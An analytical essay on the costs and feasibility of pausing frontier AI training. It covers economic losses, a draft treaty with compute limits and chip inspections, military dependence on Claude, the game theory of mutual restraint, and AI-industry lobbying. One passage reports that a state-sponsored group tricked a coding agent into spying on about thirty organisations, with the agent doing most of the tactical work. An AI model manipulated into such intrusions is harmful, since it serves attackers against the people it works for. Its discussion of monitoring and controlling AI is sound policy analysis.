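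If frontier training stopped, interest rates would probably fall, and electricians and cranes would become available for other work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that the boom has pushed up the price of memory chips, so makers of phones and ordinary computers might gain too. But the losses would come first. A pension fund would know the same day that its AI shares had dropped, whereas a couple who can afford a mortgage a year later because rates fell may never connect this with the halt. Political resistance could therefore be large even if the net loss to the economy were small.

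A market crash could also weaken the industry without any government deciding to halt it. The companies now depend on outside money, and Anthropic has warned investors that some of its suppliers may fail to deliver computing capacity if financing becomes scarce. Share prices could also fall a long way. Furman finds that seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two fifths of the rise in value of American public companies since OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half.

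A crash would be a poor substitute for a halt because it would not prohibit anyone from training new models. The chips would survive, bankrupt owners would sell them cheaply, and a government or a rich company could use them to train the next model. But a crash would reduce investors' losses from a later halt. If they had already marked the $13 billion data centre down to $6 billion, a training-only pause would cost them $1 billion instead of $8 billion.

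## Whether a pause on training alone would spare the services people rely on

The data centre in the earlier example kept $5 billion of its value in a training-only pause because its owner could still sell access to existing models. Continued access matters even more to customers such as the hospital that drafts its notes with a model, and a government would find it much harder to defend a halt that cut them off.

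### Wide use and costly removal

Anthropic's fast-growing revenue shows that AI is heavily used. But a customer would lose little without it if they could switch tomorrow to something nearly as good.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Its foreword claims that most Americans encounter AI every day without knowing it, such as when a pharmacy texts that a prescription is ready or an app estimates when dinner will arrive. Many of these services could probably run on far simpler software.

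According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb has a customer support assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. It is built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If one person could handle 50 interactions a day, Airbnb would need 1,600 people on duty every day to replace the assistant with staff. To replace Qwen with an American model, it would need some engineers for a while and might face a higher bill afterwards. Airbnb would stop using Qwen in both cases, but it would lose far more if it had to replace the assistant with staff.

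The House report is about the smaller loss. Its chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying the two companies' cheap network equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen write that once a foreign technology is that deeply embedded, removal takes years and costs taxpayers billions. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported this as a warning that Chinese models would take several years to remove if they became embedded.

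The foreword is more moderate about the models themselves, saying that replacing the products companies have built from them "can take months of work". Both estimates could be right. One company may need months to replace a model it knows about, while the country may need years to find all the copies that companies have adapted, renamed and built into other products.

The government's ban on two Anthropic models in June 2026 also provides some evidence about sudden removal. It began with a letter on 12 June that required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses that had built the models into their work stopped mid-task. Their continuity plans had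 covered a supplier's failure but not a government-ordered withdrawal, and they usually had no claim under their contracts. International access to Fable 5, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July.

This was a mild test, however. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that all its other models would stay available, and customers could still use competitors' models. Fable 5, which they lost for 19 days, had launched only three days earlier. The episode is good evidence that an abrupt withdrawal is disruptive even when customers have close substitutes, but weak evidence about how disruptive it would be to lose every model at once.

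The disruption would probably be greatest where people can no longer do the work themselves. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that AI agents are taking over the planning, writing and testing of software, and that this creates new path dependencies. This is an argument about where the industry is heading, not a measurement. For example, a bank can maintain its payment system without AI if its engineers wrote it, but if AI agents wrote it, the bank may employ nobody who has read the code.

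Security is another difficult case, because attackers would keep using AI when defenders gave it up. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. Some of that difference may be due to better-run organisations buying better tools. If a halt took AI away from defenders while criminals kept models they had already downloaded, defenders could end up worse off than before either side had AI.

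### How the halt would work

A training-only pause is meant to avoid all of these losses, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough to check whether it would. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, with a technical body to run inspections. The main rules are:

1. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only listed methods. Smaller runs need no permission.
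2. Developers may modify models that existed before the treaty, but with no more than 10^23 operations per run.
3. Within 120 days, governments register every cluster of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and gather these clusters into declared sites. The owners keep their chips and can use them remotely.
4. Inspectors follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared site.
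5. At each site, inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic check that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training.
6. Governments restrict research into stronger general-purpose models, cheaper ways of training them and better AI chips.
7. People may go on running existing models.

The treaty's first limit would forbid companies to train new models of a size that was already common in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. An export rule that President Biden issued in January 2025 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will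 be able to do, and partly because better methods would make models trained just under it more capable each year.

The rules on use are much looser. Companies could keep selling models trained above the limit before it was introduced. They could also develop specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, and the technical body could permit training runs above the limit for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars. These allowances partly answer the objection that a training-only pause would delay cures, but not for people who expect those cures to come from more capable general-purpose models.

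### Why training is easier to stop than use

As long as training a frontier model takes 10,000 chips or more, inspectors enforcing a pause on training mainly have to find large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If the same 10,000 chips were split into 625 groups of 16, each group would be small enough to stay off the register but could still run its own copy of many models, so inspectors enforcing a ban on use would have to find all 625.

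A group of 16 chips is of little use for training in secret. Scher and colleagues calculate that the group would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

That margin depends on the restrictions on research. Suppose they failed and the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three a year. After two years, those 16 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10^24-operation model in 81 days, and after four years in nine. Governments would then have to register much smaller clusters, and eventually inspect machines in ordinary offices. The rule against improving training methods therefore helps governments leave the hospital's software alone.

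Inspectors can also limit how fast chips exchange data. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer requests, so chips connected by slow cables can still serve customers but can't train a large model. In principle, this works without anyone reading what customers send, such as a hospital's notes.

### What could still interrupt services

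If a pause on training alone worked as intended, Airbnb would keep its assistant, the hospital would keep its software and the bank would keep the agents that maintain its payment system. People would keep most of the AI services they notice relying on in daily life. Investors have paid for further progress and would still lose money, and users could lose a service if those losses bankrupted its developer.

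If a developer failed, its services would probably continue in most cases. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading developers financially fragile, but expect that other companies would buy one that failed. The buyer could sell access to the developer's models without having paid to train them. Companies that run their own copies of open-weight models could keep using them even if the developer closed.

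A more practical problem is that models need maintenance. People keep finding new ways around models' safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that no current model can resist them perfectly. Without retraining, a model would also gradually become outdated. By 2029, a model finished in 2026 would have no information about drugs approved in between unless somebody updated it or gave it newer documents.

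The treaty leaves a fair amount of room for updates to existing models. The largest update it allows, 10^23 operations, would take a little over a day on 1,000 H100s. Some repairs don't require retraining the model. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic restored access in July after adding a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block attempts at writing exploits. The larger difficulty is that the same permission could help somebody make a model stronger. Ten updates of the maximum size add up to 10^24 operations, so inspectors would have to keep count of successive updates to the same model.

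AI chips also wear out, typically within a few years, so a long pause that stopped chip production would gradually halt use as well. The draft treaty lets factories replace old chips and expand modestly, but it restricts research into more efficient chips, so the cost of running a model would probably fall more slowly than it does now. If demand kept growing, customers might face higher prices or limits on use.

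Services could still improve during the pause. Engineers would keep writing better prompts, connecting models to other software and dividing long tasks among several copies. The treaty doesn't restrict prompting, and users would get better at working with models whose behavior no longer changed every few months. This is a considerable advantage for customers over a complete freeze, but it weakens safety because a model could become dangerous during the pause without any further training. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body watch for new prompting methods that make old models much more capable. The body could then lower the limits on training, but that wouldn't affect existing models.

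The most serious threat to services is the last resort that Barnett describes, switching off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. The draft treaty makes this compulsory. Devices inside the chips might eventually verify how they are used, but Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that good ones were still two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site. Some training methods are also hard to distinguish from ordinary use of a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and its developers adjust it according to the results, so much of the training consists of running the model.

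Even here, a ban on training gives users some protection because it frees chips. Suppose companies use half their chips for training and half for serving customers, and can move work freely between them. Half the chips could then be switched off without any customer losing service. The United States and China would also each have a veto over the technical body's decisions. Either could block an order to switch off its own data centres. Doing so would keep its services running but give the other side good reason to suspect cheating.

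A pause begun under present conditions could therefore probably spare most services, perhaps with some interruptions in the first months while inspectors settled in. This depends on the two governments accepting slow cables and foreign inspectors as sufficient proof that training had stopped. If they insisted on certainty, many chips would be off for years.

### When running a model becomes dangerous

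All of this assumes that existing models are safe enough to run. Barnett warns that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, including one that can automate AI research, a halt must also control its use.

How much a halt would then have to restrict depends on how many chips the model needs for dangerous work. Barnett points out that if a model is dangerous only when it runs on many chips, dangerous use may be possible only at large sites that inspectors already monitor. Most customers could then keep their services, but companies would screen their requests more closely. Many AI companies already screen requests, for example to catch people trying to make biological weapons. If a few chips are enough, governments would have to control small clusters as well.

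| What existing models can do | What a halt has to control | What users could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing catastrophic, and only limited AI research | Training | The services they have now |
| Dangerous work, but only on thousands of chips | Training, and the tasks that large sites run | Most services, with more screening |
| Dangerous work on a few chips | Training, large sites and small clusters | Models that inspectors have approved, on monitored chips |

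The last case looks difficult because the draft treaty would let people keep a cluster of 16 H100s without registering it. Such a cluster has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the largest open-weight models Barnett considered take up about 1,000. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. That is slightly too large, but somebody could compress the model further or hide a few extra chips. To control the use of a dangerous model of this size, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit considerably and extend their searches to many more businesses and laboratories.

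Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference. Inspectors could look for forbidden tasks such as AI research, or they could check that chips run only approved models. The second seems better for the hospital, since nobody would need to know what it was asking the model. It would require a way to prove which model a chip was running, and would not help with chips that inspectors hadn't found.

Some plans would regulate use from the start. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency to oversee the running of AI as well as its training. Owners of large computing systems would report how much computation they perform, and the agency could lower the permitted amount as methods improve. This would be more intrusive now, but governments wouldn't have to build a new system of control during an emergency.

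A government may also restrict use long before models become catastrophic. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the June order was the first time the United States had used export controls against access to a running model. The order withdrew two models from use but left Anthropic free to train their successors, the reverse of a training-only pause. Frightened officials may not choose the halt that does least damage to services. In this case they relented once Anthropic had tightened its safeguards, so a restriction on use can be temporary and partial.

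Models' hacking ability suggests how quickly the easy case could end. In July, British and American government institutes tested models on a simulated company network with weak defences that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. With their safeguards switched off, the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 succeeded once. That is alarming in a model anyone can download, but far from catastrophic. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

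AI research is likely to set the limit sooner. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not clear that existing models could advance AI research much just by running. They cited independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033. Jurkovic forecast a dramatic acceleration in 2027. A model counts toward this limit as soon as its training ends, even if no customer ever uses it, because its developer can use it to help build its successor.

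These dates give a rough deadline. Suppose a developer would otherwise finish a model capable of dangerous research on a few chips at the end of 2028. Governments need four months to register the chips, so the treaty would have to take effect by the end of August 2028. If it took two years to negotiate, talks would have had to begin by August 2026. If the developer would instead finish the model at the end of 2033, talks could begin as late as August 2031. On Jurkovic's view, a two-year negotiation would finish too late even if it started now.

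Governments could gain some time by stopping the largest known training runs while they negotiated. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped their leading developers, that might push the deadline back by a year or more, but each would have to trust the other before inspections had properly begun.

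### What this means for early and late halts

Supporters of an early halt could therefore reassure voters that almost everything they use today would still work, and could stress this much more than they usually do. The same point weakens one of their arguments for hurrying, because growing reliance on existing models does little to make a halt more disruptive if those models keep running. Barnett's pathways to dangerous models are a better reason to hurry.

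The losses from a late halt could rise abruptly. In the earlier model with fast-growing losses, a late incident led to a halt only if the halt was designed to spare enough services. If somebody trained an AI model before the incident that was dangerous to run even on a few chips, a halt would spare far fewer services. An incident that could have produced a halt a month earlier might then no longer be enough.

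Supporters of a late halt can reply that nobody depends on a model that has not been released. In Bostrom's scenario, developers finish a dangerous system and then hold it back while they study it, and customers could keep using the previous generation. The halt would distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, rather than training from use. Inspectors would still have to check that the developer was not secretly running the new system, but they could start with one company's data centres rather than every office with a few chips.

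The plan works much less well if the developer has already sold the dangerous model widely. Since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, withdrawing them would affect most of what its customers pay for. Many customers could go back to an older model, as they could in June, but some would need months to adapt their systems, and companies don't keep old models available forever. To preserve the option of a late halt, a government could require developers to keep one well-tested older generation ready to run, and ask hospitals and banks to check now and then that their systems still work with it. If the dangerous model was open-weight, these services could still switch to the older one, but the government would also have to find everyone who had downloaded the dangerous model.

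## Military and intelligence reliance

Armed forces use some of the same models as hospitals and banks, and a pause on training alone would leave those models running. An intelligence analyst could still have a model summarise reports overnight. But armies, unlike hospitals, also need AI to keep up with an enemy. A general who is content with an old model may become very worried once a rival has a better one.

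A training-only pause threatens only this second kind of reliance, and only if somebody else keeps training.

### What armed forces use

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI also have Pentagon contracts. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that in February 2026 xAI became the second company, after Anthropic, approved for classified work.

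Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that supplies intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used many prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. During the war with Iran, Claude condensed long reports for analysts and helped staff organise logistics data and find supply gaps, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, which cites CBS News.

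Outside such systems, military use still seems fairly shallow. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, spoke to officials who use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. One won't look at anything his or her team hasn't run through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and gets as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems, where users can't build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. Two anonymous officials are thin evidence, but if the second is at all typical, the Pentagon could gain a great deal during a training-only pause just by installing tools civilians already have.

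Much less is public about China. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama into a tool for intelligence work. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked the company's coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Both cases involved American models, and neither provides much evidence of how far Chinese commanders now depend on AI.

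### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to permit every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and thought existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance that AI makes possible.

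On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply it without the restrictions. Otherwise, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it.

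Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others in a similar position six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day and barred military contractors from any business with the company. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

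Civilian agencies moved quickly to drop Claude. The federal personnel office blocked it that same Friday, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude and told employees to find out what depended on it. Contractors also moved quickly, and ten start-ups backed by one investor stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it within about a week, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

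The Pentagon took much longer to replace Claude. The president's order allowed six months for the change, which covered the Pentagon's use of Claude in the Iran war. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved off Claude and that Maven had switched "months ago".

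The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was nearly five weeks after the deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean account of the BBC's story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

The courts have disagreed about whether any of this was legal. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but said the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the blacklisting, in a case about a designation under a different statute (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to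 rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Losing one supplier and losing them all

The Pentagon therefore needed a little over seven months to remove a model that it had used since 2024, partly during a war. The Treasury took a week, but seven months is not very slow for a military. Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He had also negotiated with Anthropic and written the case against it, so he had strong reason to describe the change favorably. The Pentagon has published no estimate of what the change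 cost.

The change was possible because three other companies had comparable models and were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. A commander who lost Claude could use ChatGPT instead, so the dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon can do without any one supplier. If a halt took every frontier model out of service, the commander would need people to do the work, and the army may have given those people other jobs. The dispute provides almost no evidence about whether the Pentagon could manage in that case.

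Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and the Pentagon now uses several, which should make it easier to remove one next time. But having several suppliers can also make an army more dependent on AI overall, because a commander who trusts that a replacement is always available will hand over more work to AI.

The court also established that once Anthropic has delivered a model to a military system, it cannot see how anyone uses the model, change it or switch it off, and that the model does not degrade by itself. A pause on training alone would therefore leave the copies on classified networks as they were. A halt on use would be harder to impose on those networks than on the public. In June Anthropic could withdraw two models from its customers within hours of deciding to, but it would need the military to switch off a model on a military network.

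Generals would probably refuse to let a body that includes Chinese inspectors shut down their AI models, since officials won't accept the risk of an unexpected shutdown even from an American company. Hegseth feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, and the majority in the Washington appeals court took that fear seriously.

### Why cyber defence favours the newest models

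The two kinds of reliance are hardest to separate in cyber defence. A program that looks for weaknesses in a bank's network becomes less useful if attackers have one that finds more of them, whereas the bank's note-taking software works equally well whatever anyone else is using.

Attackers' tools have improved quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it in eighteen months. A full attempt cost about £65. In separate tests in July 2026, the best closed models took complete control of their target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks based on real flaws in a widely used browser component, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

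Officials seem to find the newest models hard to give up. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, senior White House officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, its new model with exceptional hacking ability. The California court noted news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

The effect of a pause on cyber defence depends on who takes part. If only one country stopped training, its defenders would fall further behind foreign attackers every month. If everyone stopped, neither attackers' nor defenders' models would improve. Criminals who rely on open-weight models would still have weaker models than the closed ones used by banks and governments.

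Attacks would still improve somewhat during a joint pause. The Chinese group used mostly simple, publicly available tools, and its innovation was to organise many AI agents into one campaign, which doesn't require a new model. But Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding security flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, defenders need time more than better models, and a pause would help them catch up.

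### States that buy their AI from others

Few governments are in a position to stay ahead, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski call every other country a "dependent state". These states rely on access that the United States can withdraw at short notice, as it did in June.

Most of these countries cannot realistically build their own frontier models, because the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A country that can only just afford to compete today would need 4 to 12 times as much money in two years. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining cheaper protections: negotiated guarantees of access, domestic data centres to run models, open-weight models as a backup, shared regional projects, and better basic security.

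A training-only pause would stop the leaders from moving further ahead of these dependent states, which could go on using the models they have. But a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would also forbid these states to build their own general-purpose models above its limit. Countries that had just learned how easily Washington can cut them off might see this as a way to make their dependence permanent. Guaranteed access to existing models could be a fair exchange for signing.

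### When both sides would hold back

Whether the two leaders would observe a pause is a separate problem, and the two-country game Carlsmith describes is useful for thinking about it. He assumes the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first while its rival holds back, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

To see when restraint is stable, the outcomes need values. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100 and a world its rival leads at 20. Carlsmith assumes that a world in which neither rushed would fall somewhere between the last two, so take the midpoint, 60. If both rush, suppose each is equally likely to finish first. The country can then expect:

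| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 29 |

The last figure is the average of 50 and 8. The country does better to hold back if its rival holds back, since 54 is more than 50, and to rush if its rival rushes. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better to rush whatever the other did, so restraint would collapse without enforcement.

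Expectations matter a great deal in a stag hunt, and Carlsmith warns that a government that assumes its opponent will race may cause the race it fears. In some versions, a country should hold back even against a rival that rushes. A country that valued a rival-led world at 80 would expect 32 from holding back and 41 from joining the race. But if its own project added a separate 25% risk of killing everyone, the 41 would fall to about 31, slightly less than it would expect from holding back.

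Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader who sees no risk of extinction can ruin the chance of an agreement for everyone, because that leader would reject even one that was certain to hold.

### How military value changes the game

As AI becomes more useful in war, a country has more to fear from a world its rival leads. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of what might make a lead decisive, such as AI that could locate nuclear submarines, which now survive a first strike because nobody can find them. Suppose the value of a rival-led world falls from 20 to 5. The midpoint falls to 52.5, so mutual restraint is worth about 47. Rushing alone is worth 50, so restraint is no longer stable. With Carlsmith's risks and the midpoint calculated in the same way, restraint becomes unstable once the country values a rival-led world below about 11.

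Better evidence of danger makes restraint easier to sustain. If both governments came to believe that rushing alone carried a 60% risk rather than 50%, it would be worth only 40, and restraint, worth 47, would be stable again. Military reliance therefore makes a late agreement harder only if it grows faster than leaders' fear of the technology, as it probably has so far, at least in Washington.

Military value also raises the standard of proof a country needs that its rival is holding back. In the original table, a country that holds back gains 4 points if its rival does the same and loses 21 if the rival is secretly rushing, so it should hold back only if it puts the chance of cheating below 16%. If it valued a rival-led world at 50 instead of 20, it could tolerate a chance of up to about 54%. Two countries therefore need much better inspections if they expect AI to decide the next war.

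A threat of sabotage could partly replace inspections by discouraging countries from rushing ahead alone, but it could also start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon.

### What arms-control scholars have found

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed past attempts to control weapons and concluded that states are more likely to restrain weapons they find horrifying or destabilising than weapons they find very useful. They also found that an agreement needs a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, and some way to check compliance. States have given up useful weapons at times, but frontier AI is a hard case because its military uses range from drafting documents to selecting targets.

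*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains that states often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them both because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal where a country is weak. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) finds that this problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian versions look alike and that are widely used in both the armed forces and the economy.

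Military and civilian uses of AI chips are increasingly hard to separate. The Pentagon now runs versions of the same ChatGPT that office workers use. If it ran them in the large data centres where companies train models, inspectors looking for forbidden training would have to enter sites that also handle intelligence work, and the Pentagon would want to keep them out.

Governments could partly avoid this problem by keeping classified work in separate, smaller sites with slow connections and leaving the large sites open to inspectors, since only training needs a large, fast-connected site. They would need to separate the two soon, because moving a military system that commanders use every day could take as long as removing Claude did. The separation would also stop working once a model running on only a few chips could be dangerous, because inspectors would then need access to the small classified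 sites too.

### Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a real agreement between rivals about military AI, but neither country had to give up anything it wanted, and neither can check whether the other is complying.

President Trump has been unwilling to go much further. In early October 2026, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi, and instead announced the voluntary accord with American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

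A hotline for AI incidents is compatible with that position, because nobody has to slow down or admit an inspector. It would still be worth having. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test that went wrong, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. Officials who used the line would also get some practice in telling each other the truth about their AI. But a hotline would not show that the other side had stopped training, and on the figures above, a government would need to know that before it held back.

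## The political power of AI companies

Even if the US and Chinese governments both wanted to hold back on AI, each would face opposition at home. In the United States, much of it would come from the companies that build AI. Polls suggest that most Americans are worried about the technology, but a handful of companies could still prevail over them.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a few companies can out-lobby a public that has more at stake. Suppose a new rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $25 billion, and the companies would lose $10 billion. If $10 million of lobbying lowers the chance of the rule by one percentage point, a company that pays for it reduces its own expected loss by $20 million, even if the other four contribute nothing. The public could match the companies'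 spending if every adult gave 50 cents. But no one person's 50 cents makes a noticeable difference, and people who give nothing get the same $100 if the rule passes, so most of them will leave it to others.

Growth gives AI companies a larger lobbying advantage over voters, and can do so even as the industry loses public support. If each company's stake rises tenfold, to $20 billion, the same percentage point is worth $200 million, so each company has reason to lobby much harder. Voters might meanwhile come to dislike AI so much that the rule is worth $200 to each of them, but one voter's donation would still make no difference.

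People who fear extinction have far more than $100 at stake in a halt, but Olson's problem still applies to them, because one person's letter barely changes the odds and the benefit would go to everyone alive, including people in countries that did nothing.

Olson thought large groups mostly organise when they can offer members something outsiders don't get. Workers join a union for protection at work, and the union can then lobby on their behalf. Smaller groups can organise without such rewards if the harm falls directly on them, as it does on people who live beside a planned data centre. That may be partly why opponents of AI have done well in local votes on data centres.

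### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. These sums are small relative to the companies' revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone takes in $7.5 million in about an hour. Older technology companies also spend heavily on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the quarter, the most of any Big Tech company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

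Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report. In the same six months, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and the White House banned two of its models. Some of the extra lobbying was probably a response to these actions, so higher spending is weak evidence of greater influence.

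### Money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest in AI, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. By April 2026, the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

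Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit (KERA News, 2026). According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the company stipulated that none of its money should go to elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sataua's account of the closest and most expensive races includes these:

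| Race | Who spent, and on what | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| The same | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | A Leading the Future arm and a pro-data-centre group, for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | A Leading the Future arm, for Aaron Flint | $590,000 | Flint lost |
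| Florida 25th District | A Leading the Future arm, for Jared Moskowitz | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| The same | A Public First arm, for Scott Singer | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | A Public First arm, for Pete Ricketts | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and his defeat in the June primary was Leading the Future's most prominent success. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Outside groups together spent more than $40 million on the race, so it is hard to know whether Leading the Future's $8.1 million decided the outcome.

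After the primaries, the industry became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

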